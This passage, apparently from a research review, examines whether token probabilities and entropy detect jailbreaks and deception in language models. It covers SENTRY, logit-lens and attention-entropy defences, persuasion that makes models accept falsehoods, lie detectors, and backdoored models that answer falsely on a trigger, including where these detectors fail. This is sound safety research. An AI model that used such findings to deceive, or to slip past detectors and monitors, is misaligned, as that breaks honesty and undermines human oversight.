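Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues ran an early test in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2024). They took three harmful requests that the chat versions of Llama 2 refuse, and rewrote each as a needlessly complicated version that the models were unlikely to refuse. They sampled 25 replies to each version and estimated the entropy of the replies. The entropy was 2.1 to 3.3 times as high for the complicated versions with the 7-billion-parameter model, and 2.7 to 3.6 times as high with the 70-billion-parameter one. It fell when the larger model simplified the complicated prompts before they were answered. For one request to the smaller model, the entropy was 164 for the original, 339 for the complicated version and 213 after simplification.

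Values this large must be sums over whole replies, because the entropy of a single token cannot exceed 10.4 nats with Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary. Reply length could therefore explain much of the gap. At 0.6 nats per token, a 150-token refusal totals 90 nats and a 500-token answer totals 300, although the model is equally certain in both. Steindl and colleagues also give no success rate for the attack, and three requests is a very small sample.

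A later study by some of the same researchers removes the problem of length. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, read only the first ten tokens of every reply. Their detector, SENTRY, calculates

S = Σᵢ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the token that the model chose and wᵢ is a weight. The weights add up to one and are larger for tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence more. The researchers call S an entropy, but they used greedy decoding, so pᵢ is always the probability of the likeliest token. The score is in effect first-token confidence extended to ten tokens, with the sign reversed. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the chosen token, and a score of 0.44 to one of 0.64.

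They gave eight models 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly worded harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks. The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of each group:

| Model | Score, harmless | Score, plain harmful | Score, jailbreak | Complied, plain harmful | Complied, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
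| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

On six of the models, jailbreaks scored about three to eight times as high as harmless prompts. Vicuna was the exception, as it was for first-token confidence. It complied with nearly all the jailbreaks and was slightly more certain about them than about harmless prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to its weak safety training.

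The results for plain harmful requests were similar. Mistral complied with 62% of them, yet its average score was close to its average for harmless prompts, so at least some models will start to help with a harmful request without becoming much more uncertain. The compliance figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, which the researchers say works poorly for Mistral and Vicuna. It also works poorly for the DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers. At least half of the DeepSeek model's jailbreak scores were 0.81, which suggests that it opened most of those replies with the same words.

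As a detector, SENTRY flags a prompt if the score is above the 75th percentile for harmless prompts, so by design it flags one harmless prompt in four. It caught every successful attack on Llama-3-8B but only 33% of those on Vicuna.

### Refusals compared with harmful answers

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, compared safe and harmful replies to 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four chat models. They calculated the entropy of the full next-token distribution at each position and averaged it over the reply, so a long reply does not score higher merely by being long. The effect size in the table is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column comes from a separate test with 20 kinds of attack:

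| Model | Entropy, safe replies | Entropy, harmful replies | Effect size | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.02 | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.58 | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.94 | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.83 | 17.2% |

Harmful replies had a higher average entropy on every model, but the two groups overlap considerably. If the values were normally distributed with equal spread, these effect sizes would correspond to AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.76. The difference is real, but the signal is too weak to call "reliable", as the paper does.

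The table shows no such link across the four models. Llama-3.1-8B was the most certain in its safe replies and Qwen2.5-3B the least, but attacks succeeded about equally often against both. Four models are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support the idea that a generally uncertain model is easier to jailbreak.

Shen and colleagues also compared entropy across groups of tokens. It was lowest at words that express refusal or name a risk, such as "I cannot" and "illegal", higher at ordinary words, and highest at words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "steps". They conclude that the models "know" when they should refuse. A simpler explanation is that refusals are formulaic, so they are easy to predict, whereas a detailed answer on any subject can be worded in many ways.

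The comparison doesn't include helpful answers to harmless requests, so it can't show which explanation is better. If those answers also had an entropy around 1.1, the difference in entropy would distinguish refusals from answers, not safe replies from harmful ones. In SENTRY, which did include harmless prompts, Llama-3 models were about as certain over the first ten tokens when answering those prompts as when refusing plain harmful requests. The formulaic wording of refusals therefore doesn't explain everything, at least at the start of a reply.

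### Rewarding certainty

If a model's most certain reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal, training it to prefer certain replies should make it refuse more often. Shen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and the reward r for a reply is its average entropy with a minus sign. The training then compares each reply with the other three:

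A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose the four replies have entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2. Their values of A are 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13, so the training makes the first two replies more likely and the last two less likely. No person or judge labels any reply. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

The researchers used about 15,000 prompts and compared several rewards. These are the resulting attack success rates:

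| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| Low entropy | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Low perplexity | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Random | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| High entropy | 27.9% | 23.7% |

The random reward had almost no effect, so further training alone does not explain the improvement. Rewarding high entropy made both models more vulnerable, but it also made them worse at other tasks. Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 66.3 to 56.2, so part of the loss of safety may come from general damage to the model.

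When this training ran longer, the models began to refuse some harmless questions, so the researchers stopped it after 30 steps. They report that scores for mathematics, programming and conversation mostly held up, but none of those tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

All four models in the study already refused most attacks before the training. On a model like Vicuna, whose most certain reply to a harmful request is often to comply, the same reward might make compliance more likely.

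### Entropy between the layers

The entropies so far come from the model's output, where the output matrix turns the last hidden state into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers:

z = W h

Here h is the hidden state at some layer, W is the output matrix and z is a list of logits. Softmax turns z into the next-token distribution the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. This distribution can be distorted because the model did not learn to make its earlier hidden states fit the output matrix.

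Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used the logit lens at eight layers to calculate the entropy at every token of a prompt, before the model had written anything. They then summarised the resulting series. Some summaries, such as the mean and the maximum, ignore the order of the tokens, while others measure a trend. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of positions in which entropy rises from the earlier token to the later one, minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction the researchers associate with harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

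For example, if the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, entropy falls in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so τ = (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67. Entropy falls in two of the three steps, so monotonicity for Llama would be 0.67.

The researchers compared three collections of harmful prompts with two of harmless ones. The table gives the average AUC over the six pairings, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model and at the last layer:

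| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, 69% | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, 69% | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Mean entropy, 69% | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Maximum entropy, 69% | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |
| Monotonicity, last layer | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.656 |
| Kendall's τ, last layer | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.553 |
| Mean entropy, last layer | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
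| Maximum entropy, last layer | 0.576 | 0.652 | 0.844 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that trends distinguish the prompts better than averages do, and that the middle of the network is more informative than the output, but both advantages depend on the model and the measure. At the 69% layer, monotonicity beats the mean on all three models. On Llama and Qwen, however, the mean does best at the last layer, where it comes within 0.03 of monotonicity's result at the 69% layer. Monotonicity on Llama also does well outside the middle layers, already reaching 0.931 an eighth of the way through the network. On Gemma, the maximum beats both trends at both depths. The paper's main text gives lower values for the trends at Gemma's last layer, 0.567 for monotonicity and 0.458 for τ, which would make the drop from the 69% layer steeper.

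The paper calls the harmful prompts jailbreaks, but AdvBench and the other two collections consist mainly of harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak technique. The researchers did not check whether any prompt got a harmful reply. Their AUCs measure how well entropy separates one set of prompts from another, not whether an uncertain model is easier to jailbreak.

A further test casts doubt on even that separation. When the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, which pairs its harmful requests with harmless ones on related subjects, the average AUC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the measure usually gave the harmless prompts the more suspicious scores. For one of the harmful collections, the AUC on Llama was 0.09, so the measure separated the two groups well but in the wrong direction. The researchers say that it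 reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful.

Prompt length is an obvious possible explanation. Entropy is often high at the start of a prompt, where the model has little context, and then falls. This early stretch may make up most of a one-sentence request but only a small part of a long prompt. The researchers say that length influences entropy, but they leave a comparison with a simple measure of length to future work.

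### Entropy of attention

*TERM* (Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation) uses a different quantity under the same name. Attention heads decide how much each earlier token counts when the model processes the current one, and the weights of a head add up to one. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, calculate the entropy of these weights:

H = −(1 / ln K) Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ

where aᵢ is the weight on token i and K is the number of tokens included. The result is 0 if a head attends to a single token and 1 if it attends to all of them equally. A model can spread its attention widely and still be certain of the next token, so this entropy isn't a measure of uncertainty about the reply.

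Dang and colleagues warn that the raw value is no reliable sign of risk, because harmless prompts can lead to widely spread attention and encoded attacks to narrow attention. They compare it instead with the same model's value at the end of the user's prompt:

ΔH = H_now − H_prompt − δ

Here δ is a small margin. If attention during the reply stays more diffuse than it was for the prompt, a control signal C builds up over several tokens. The system multiplies one layer's change to the hidden states by 1 − βC, with a minimum of −1, where β sets the strength. A factor of 0.5 halves the layer's contribution, and a negative factor reverses it.

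In the researchers' tests with seven kinds of attack, the defence raised the share of attacks that the models resisted from 38.1% to 97.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 41.4% to 98.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3% to 89.3% on Gemma-2-9B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than before. On Llama, for example, the refusal rate for these requests fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. The gains on other models varied widely, and on Qwen3-8B the share of attacks resisted rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%.

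The researchers tested Llama with parts of the method removed. Without the comparison with the prompt, the model still resisted 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of harmless requests. Without the ability to reverse the layer's contribution, it resisted only 41.7% of attacks. The change to the hidden states therefore provides most of the protection, and the calibrated entropy mainly keeps that change from spoiling answers to harmless requests. The researchers describe C as a control signal rather than a label of harmfulness because harmless replies can also produce sustained deviations.

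### Conflict, unfamiliar text or length?

Shen and colleagues attribute the higher entropy of harmful replies to competition between refusing and complying, which may also lower first-token confidence. If they are right, a model with weak safety training should show little uncertainty, and Vicuna did show little.

Steindl and colleagues give more weight to unfamiliar text as the explanation. A jailbreak moves the prompt away from the kind of text on which the developers trained the model to refuse, and the model's predictions are less certain there. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from conflict, because simplifying the prompts made the wording familiar again but also brought back requests that the model had learned to refuse. Either explanation would account for the drop in entropy.

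Other results suggest that unfamiliarity is not the full explanation. Vicuna and Falcon both stayed certain under jailbreaks with very odd wording, although one complied and the other refused. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, every prompt was a jailbreak attempt, so strange wording appeared in prompts that led to safe replies as well as those that led to harmful ones. Strange wording could still contribute to the gap if the attacks that succeeded most often were also the strangest.

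Conflict can't explain everything either. The Llama and Gemma models that Nikolenko and colleagues used are base models without the safety training that produces refusals, yet entropy still distinguished the harmful prompts. Length and style are more plausible explanations for those results. But the results come from models reading prompts, and a signal in the prompt can have a different cause from a signal in the reply.

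Reply length probably matters for the totals in the 2024 study but not for SENTRY, which always reads ten tokens. Harmless prompts formatted like attacks would better test the other two explanations, because they are as unfamiliar as attacks but give the model no reason to refuse. Replies with high entropy would point to unfamiliar text as the explanation, while replies with the usual entropy would point to conflict. SENTRY's three groups of prompts include no prompts like these.

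### Cause or companion?

A jailbreak may weaken a model's refusal and raise its entropy at the same time, so a link between uncertainty and successful attacks does not show that uncertainty makes a model vulnerable.

The training experiment with reversed rewards comes closest to a causal test, because reversing the reward also reversed the change in attack success rate. But the reward acted on whole replies, and favouring low entropy favoured refusals. The training therefore changed both how certain the models were and how inclined they were to refuse, and the stronger inclination to refuse may explain all of the drop in attack success rate. TERM changes hidden states in response to attention and does not manipulate uncertainty about the next token.

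Temperature is a more direct way to change uncertainty, because it changes the entropy of the output without changing the logits. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, its chance of complying rises from 10% to 25%. This agrees with Howard and colleagues, who found that some refusals disappear at temperature 2. But if the model complies with probability 0.9 at temperature 1, the same change lowers compliance to 75%, which makes the model slightly safer. The effect of added randomness on safety therefore depends on whether the model leans towards refusing or complying, which entropy does not measure.

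A cleaner experiment would change the entropy without changing that direction. Developers could train one copy of a model to always refuse in the same words and another to refuse just as often but in many different words, then attack both. The copy with varied refusals would have much higher entropy at the first token. If it resisted jailbreaks as well as the other copy, uncertainty about wording would not be a weakness, and only uncertainty about whether to refuse would matter.

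## Do token probabilities show when a model is deceived or deceiving?

A language model can be deceived or can deceive others. Someone can put a falsehood in the prompt that makes the model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. The model can also state something false even though its other answers show that it has the correct information. Both differ from complying with a harmful request, because a model that gives accurate instructions for a crime may deceive nobody.

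It is hard to show that a model is deceiving, because a false statement may be an ordinary mistake. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. The correct answer is Intel. A model that always answers "AMD" is hallucinating, and one that names a different company each time is guessing. If a model answers "Intel" to the plain question but "AMD" whenever the user claims to be a loyal AMD customer, Wu and colleagues classify this as deception, because the model has shown that it can give the right answer. But deceiving and being deceived can be hard to tell apart, since one could equally say that the user's remark misled the model.

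### When a model accepts a falsehood

Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They then had a model write an explanation arguing for the wrong verdict, and asked again with the explanation in the prompt. GPT-3.5's share of correct verdicts fell from nearly 70% to 20%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the explanations moved the model towards the wrong verdict rather than just confusing it. The researchers recorded only the verdicts and left the logits to future work, so their results don't show how much probability GPT-3.5 gave its wrong verdicts.

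Xu, Lin and colleagues did look at probabilities in an earlier study, *The Earth is Flat because* (2023). They took factual questions that a model answered correctly and sent the model up to four messages arguing for a wrong answer. After each message they asked the original question again, then deleted that question and its answer so they couldn't influence the next turn. By the fourth message, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7% of questions, ChatGPT on 50.1% and the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 78.2%.

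The separate check matters because a model can agree with a user in conversation and still answer the question correctly. In between a quarter and almost half of the conversations, depending on the dataset, ChatGPT did this at least once. A detector that used only the probabilities of the conversational replies would have wrongly classified this polite agreement as a changed answer.

More recent models also give in to persuasion. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, under sustained misleading persuasion. In one conversation in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first resists the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepts it when the user stops arguing about facts and appeals to the trust between them.

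### A probability that falls before the answer changes

Take an invented yes/no question whose correct answer is "No". Let d be the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". If the model considers no other tokens, the probability of "No" at temperature 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose that d starts at 4.6 and that each misleading message lowers it by 1.5:

| Messages so far | Logit difference d | Probability of "No" | Greedy answer |
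|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.990 | No |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.957 | No |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.832 | No |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.525 | No |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.198 | Yes |

Someone who saw only the answers would notice nothing until the fourth message. The probabilities give an earlier warning, but it is weak at first. The first message lowers the probability by 3 percentage points and the third by 31, although both have the same effect on the logits, so the logit difference is the better quantity to track. It also distinguishes between answers whose probabilities look equally high. An answer with a probability of 0.999 has a logit difference of 6.9, and it would take one more message to change than the answer in the table.

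If every message had the same effect, initial confidence would predict exactly which answers change first. An answer that began with d = 2, or a probability of 0.881, would change after two messages. Real arguments vary in their effect, so the prediction is less precise. Xu and colleagues found that, on yes/no questions, Llama-2-7B tended to start with a lower probability when it later accepted the falsehood than when it kept its answer or said that it didn't know. The two distributions overlap, and comparing them doesn't test how well the initial probability predicts which answers will change. Some of the low-confidence answers may also have been lucky guesses, in which case the model lost little knowledge by abandoning them.

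Persuasion does not always lower a model's confidence either. When Llama kept its answer, its confidence generally fell after one message, but after four messages both very low and very high values had become more common. Xu and colleagues compare the high values to the backfire effect in psychology, in which people hold a view more firmly after someone has argued against it.

Low confidence is also a poor sign that a model has already accepted a falsehood. In the illustration that opens Xu and colleagues' paper, the model's confidence is 99% in the correct answer at the start, 67% during the conversation and 94% in the wrong answer at the end. An alarm for low confidence would go off during the conversation but stop by the end. A fall in probability shows only that the conversation is influencing the model. Correcting a model's mistake has the same effect, so an observer needs to know which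 answer is right to distinguish correction from deception.

When persuasion changes a model's answer, the change lasts only as long as the persuasive text stays in the context, because the conversation doesn't alter the model's weights. In *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) confirm that a model has changed its answer by asking the original question again without the persuasion. If they removed the whole conversation, the model would have its original prompt and the same probabilities, so its answer could differ only by chance. The check makes more sense if they keep the conversation and add no new argument.

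### Why a lie can be as probable as the truth

A next-token probability measures how well a token fits the text before it, and a lie may fit that text better than the truth. A model that answers a yes/no question correctly with probability 0.95 may give the false answer with the same probability if prompted to lie, which leaves first-token confidence and entropy unchanged.

Telling a model to lie can raise the entropy of its answer to an open question. A model asked for the capital of France may give "Paris" a probability of 0.95. If told to lie, it may divide its probability equally among "Rome", "London", "Berlin" and "Madrid", which gives an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy rises because there are several suitable lies. A request for any European capital other than Paris would spread the probability just as widely, even though every answer would be true.

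Averaging over a long reply makes even this effect hard to see. If a 500-token reply contains one false token with probability 0.25, and the true token would have had probability 0.95, the false token lowers the average probability by only 0.0014. The average mostly depends on how predictable the other 499 tokens are.

### Uncertainty under instructions to lie

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) measured both probability and entropy in Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. It used 100 two-option ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 DeceptionBench scenarios in which a role or outside pressure gives a reason to deceive, and 334 items from the honesty test MASK. Each model answered under five instructions. A neutral one asked for an answer, and a persuasive one asked for a correct answer in a convincing style. The other three asked for a factually incorrect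 answer that was stated plainly, made to appear honest ("credible"), or made to appear honest with maximum certainty ("inflated").

For a response of n tokens, the mean sampled-token probability is

C = (1/n) Σₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token that the decoder picked at step t. The researchers also calculated the entropy at each step over the 50 likeliest tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, and averaged it over the response. Both averages cover everything the model wrote, including its reasoning.

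With the neutral instruction on ThoughtCrime, the mean probability was 0.631 for Qwen, 0.736 for GPT-OSS and 0.672 for GLM. The table shows how much each of the other instructions changed the two measures on the same dilemmas, with entropy in nats:

| Instruction | Qwen, probability | Qwen, entropy | GPT-OSS, probability | GPT-OSS, entropy | GLM, probability | GLM, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
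| Persuasive | +0.015 | −0.051 | −0.012 | +0.034 | +0.005 | −0.013 |
| Plain falsehood | +0.038 | −0.135 | −0.047 | +0.155 | −0.016 | +0.042 |
| Credible falsehood | +0.017 | −0.055 | −0.068 | +0.226 | −0.025 | +0.073 |
| Inflated falsehood | +0.021 | −0.070 | −0.056 | +0.181 | −0.029 | +0.083 |

When told to state a falsehood, GPT-OSS and GLM became less certain and Qwen became more certain, although Qwen's change for credible falsehoods was within the margin of error. On DeceptionBench and MASK, credible and inflated falsehoods again made GPT-OSS less certain but had little effect on the other two models. Asad and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change depends on the model and is not a common sign of deception.

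The false answers themselves can't account for changes of this size. GPT-OSS wrote about 707 tokens per response when asked for a credible falsehood, so a drop of 0.068 in the average token probability adds up to about 48 over the whole response. No token's probability can fall by more than 1, so the drop must be spread over at least 48 tokens. The instruction made responses longer and probably also changed how the model reasoned.

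The researchers also averaged the probabilities of the final answer's tokens alone. On ThoughtCrime, these were the results:

| Model | Neutral | Plain falsehood | Credible falsehood | Inflated falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.973 | 0.853 | 0.789 | 0.767 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| GLM | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.940 | 0.944 |

GPT-OSS and GLM's answers were about as probable when the models were told to be wrong as when they answered normally. Qwen's answers became less probable even though its responses as a whole became more predictable, so whether probability rises or falls can depend on which tokens are measured as well as on the model. The instruction may not have made clear which option Qwen should choose, because "factually incorrect" is an odd way to describe a choice in an ethical dilemma. The figures for Qwen and GLM are less complete, since the researchers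 could locate the answer in only 72% to 94% of Qwen's responses and 58% to 73% of GLM's.

### Likelihood and belief

The word "confidence" in the paper's title mainly refers to what the models reported about their own answers. After answering, each model rated how likely the answer was to be true (reported belief) and how firmly it could defend it (commitment). Deceptive answers often came with low belief and higher commitment. When the instruction changed from asking for a credible falsehood to asking for an inflated one, average commitment in deceptive responses rose by between 0.14 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean token probability barely reflected this rise, changing by at most 0.012.

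Token probabilities can also be used to test more directly whether a model rates an answer as true. The researchers gave Qwen and GLM the finished answer in a fresh conversation, without the original instruction, and used the probability of "True" as the model's estimate of whether the answer was true. This measure, P(True), is also a next-token probability, but it comes from a different question than the one that produced the answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and the first word of its answer has a 0.6 probability of being "Paris" and a 0.4 probability of being "The", because it might write "The capital is Paris". The different possible wordings lower the probability of "Paris", but P(True) for the answer "Paris" could still be 0.99. Under an instruction to lie, "Rome" could have a probability of 0.9 as an answer and a P(True) of 0.01.

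Asad and colleagues compared how well these measures detected deception when nobody had asked for a false answer. The positive cases were responses that GPT-5-Nano had classed as deceptive after reading the question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. These are the AUCs, with low values of each measure as the sign of deception:

| Measure | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
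|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Mean token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Asking the model worked best in all four cases and needs no access to probabilities. GPT-OSS was an exception on DeceptionBench, where mean token probability had an AUC of 0.754, compared with 0.600 for reported belief. However, these AUCs are based on only 33 and 27 deceptive responses.

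It is somewhat unclear what the measures detect, because responses that help someone else mislead people are labelled deceptive. One example is Qwen's advice on how to describe counterfeit fashion to customers. Giving that advice is closer to complying with a harmful request than to lying to the user, and it isn't clear what a model is rating when it estimates whether such advice is "factually correct".

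Wu and colleagues infer belief from behaviour instead. Their test describes which of a group of invented people can contact each other, and asks whether a message can get from one person to another. The first of their two scores compares questions of equal difficulty whose correct answers are "Yes" and "No":

ρ = ln [ P("Yes" when "Yes" is correct) / P("No" when "No" is correct) ]

A model that is right 90% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second has a score of ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41, which indicates a systematic preference. The full version of the score also reverses the questions to cancel any general bias toward the word "Yes". The other score is the probability that the model gets a hard question wrong and a simpler, related question right in the same conversation. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the simpler question as the model's belief, and they regard high values on both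 scores as strong evidence of deception. For most of the 16 models they tested, the scores rose together and increased with difficulty.

A model with no hidden aim could produce the same result. If it checks short chains of contacts correctly but treats long ones as complete, it will be biased towards "Yes" on hard questions and contradict its own simple answers. This shortcut would also have a larger effect on longer chains, so the increase with difficulty doesn't favour either explanation.

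### Reading the answers to other questions

Even when a lie is not improbable, it may affect the model's later answers. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) builds a detector on this idea. The paper defines a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under an ordinary prompt. The detector follows a suspected lie with 48 fixed yes/no questions unrelated to it, each put to the model from the same point in the conversation. A simple classifier, trained on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, then uses the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the model has lied.

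The classifier can use either the plain answers or the difference in log-probability between them:

xᵢ = ln P("yes") − ln P("no")

If a lie raises the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.45, the model still answers "no", but xᵢ moves from −0.85 to −0.20. The researchers trained separate classifiers on questions about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", on factual questions, and on questions that are ambiguous or meaningless. The table gives the AUC with plain answers, followed by the AUC with log-probabilities:

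| Kind of lie | Questions about lying | Factual questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to reach a goal in a role-play | 0.71, 0.85 | 0.53, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.81 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.71 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46, 0.73 | 0.44, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.53 |
| Prompted lies by other models | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 | 0.78, 0.75 |

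Log-probabilities helped in most cases, sometimes a great deal. The role-play result is the most relevant to unprompted deception because those prompts gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. One prompt cast it as a salesperson whose dogs were prone to illness.

The detector seems to respond to a general readiness to lie, since its output correlated strongly with how often the model lied in its next answers (r = 0.84 to 0.96). It raised a false alarm if the prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so, and it could miss a lie if the prompt then told the model to be truthful from then on. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it was not just reacting to false text in the conversation. They warn that some situations would need a different threshold, which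 an operator can set only with labelled examples.

### Models trained to give false answers

Most of these lies came from prompts, which can affect the answers to every later question. A model that has learned to deceive through training may show fewer signs of it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested detectors on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. According to Asad and colleagues, the paper found that detectors based on log-probabilities or hidden states did substantially worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt.

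A detector may fail on a model organism, however, because training changed what the model treats as true, in which case its false answer is not a lie. Asad and colleagues examined this possibility with models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's first name or an informal greeting. In the six combinations of model and trigger that worked as intended, average reported belief in the false answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, compared with about 0.05 to 0.12 for falsehoods that models told on instruction.

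Mean token probability did better here than in the earlier tests. In five of the six combinations, it separated false answers from correct ones with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.98, and it often beat reported belief. This may be because the trigger pushes a model into responses that the rest of its training made less likely. In the sixth combination, a version of Qwen2.5-72B whose trigger was a woman's name, mean token probability was 0.896 for false answers and 0.890 for correct ones. Reported belief was also nearly the same for both, at 0.866 and 0.889, so neither measure separated them.

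## How far can the signal be trusted in a deployed system?

Researchers usually test detectors on open models because anyone who runs such a model can read all of its next-token probabilities. A company that runs a commercial model can do the same, but its customers and outside researchers checking the model's safety see only what the company's interface returns. For some of the most capable models, the interface returns only text.

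### Who can read the probabilities?

OpenAI's interface can return the log-probability of each token in the reply, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives, but not for every model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, provides no log-probabilities and does not let customers set the temperature. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't mention either restriction.

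For the smaller GPT-6 models, access to log-probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it replies. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, tells them to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it. The guide implies, but does not state, that these three models return log-probabilities when reasoning is off. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its interfaces, warns that support for such options can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

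Support for log-probabilities can also be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 could return one alternative per token but gave a server error when asked for two or more. Another later found that GPT-5.4 could return 20, but that GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format, but in September 2025 its documentation listed the log-probability option as ignored for these requests.

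Some methods need much more than these interfaces offer:

| Method | What it reads | Are 20 alternatives per token enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SENTRY | Probability of the chosen token at ten positions | Yes |
| First-token confidence at temperature 1 | Probability of the likeliest first token | Yes |
| First-token confidence at another temperature | All first-token logits | Only for an approximation |
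| Single-pass detection | 50 likeliest tokens at five positions | Not in its original form |
| ProbGuard | 50 likeliest tokens at each position | Not in the form tested |
| Compliance–refusal margin | Logits of all the tokens on two word lists | No |
| Repeated sampling | Finished replies | It needs no probabilities |

Candogan and colleagues' version of single-pass detection for OpenAI's models needs only five alternatives per token, but it raised many false alarms.

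A short list of token probabilities is a particular problem for a detector that changes the temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose the 20 listed tokens hold 98% of the probability and 50,000 others share the remaining 2% equally. The square roots of the listed probabilities add up to at most 4.4, while those of the unlisted ones add up to 31.6, so the unlisted tokens would hold most of the probability at temperature 2. Real distributions are less even, but an operator can't tell from a short list how uneven they are.

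Reasoning models add another obstacle. The refusal cliff that Yin and colleagues found suggests measuring the probabilities after the reasoning ends, but OpenAI doesn't give customers probabilities when its GPT-6 models reason. Customers can still sample many replies and have a judge label them, which measures the risk of a harmful reply but gives no warning before one begins.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

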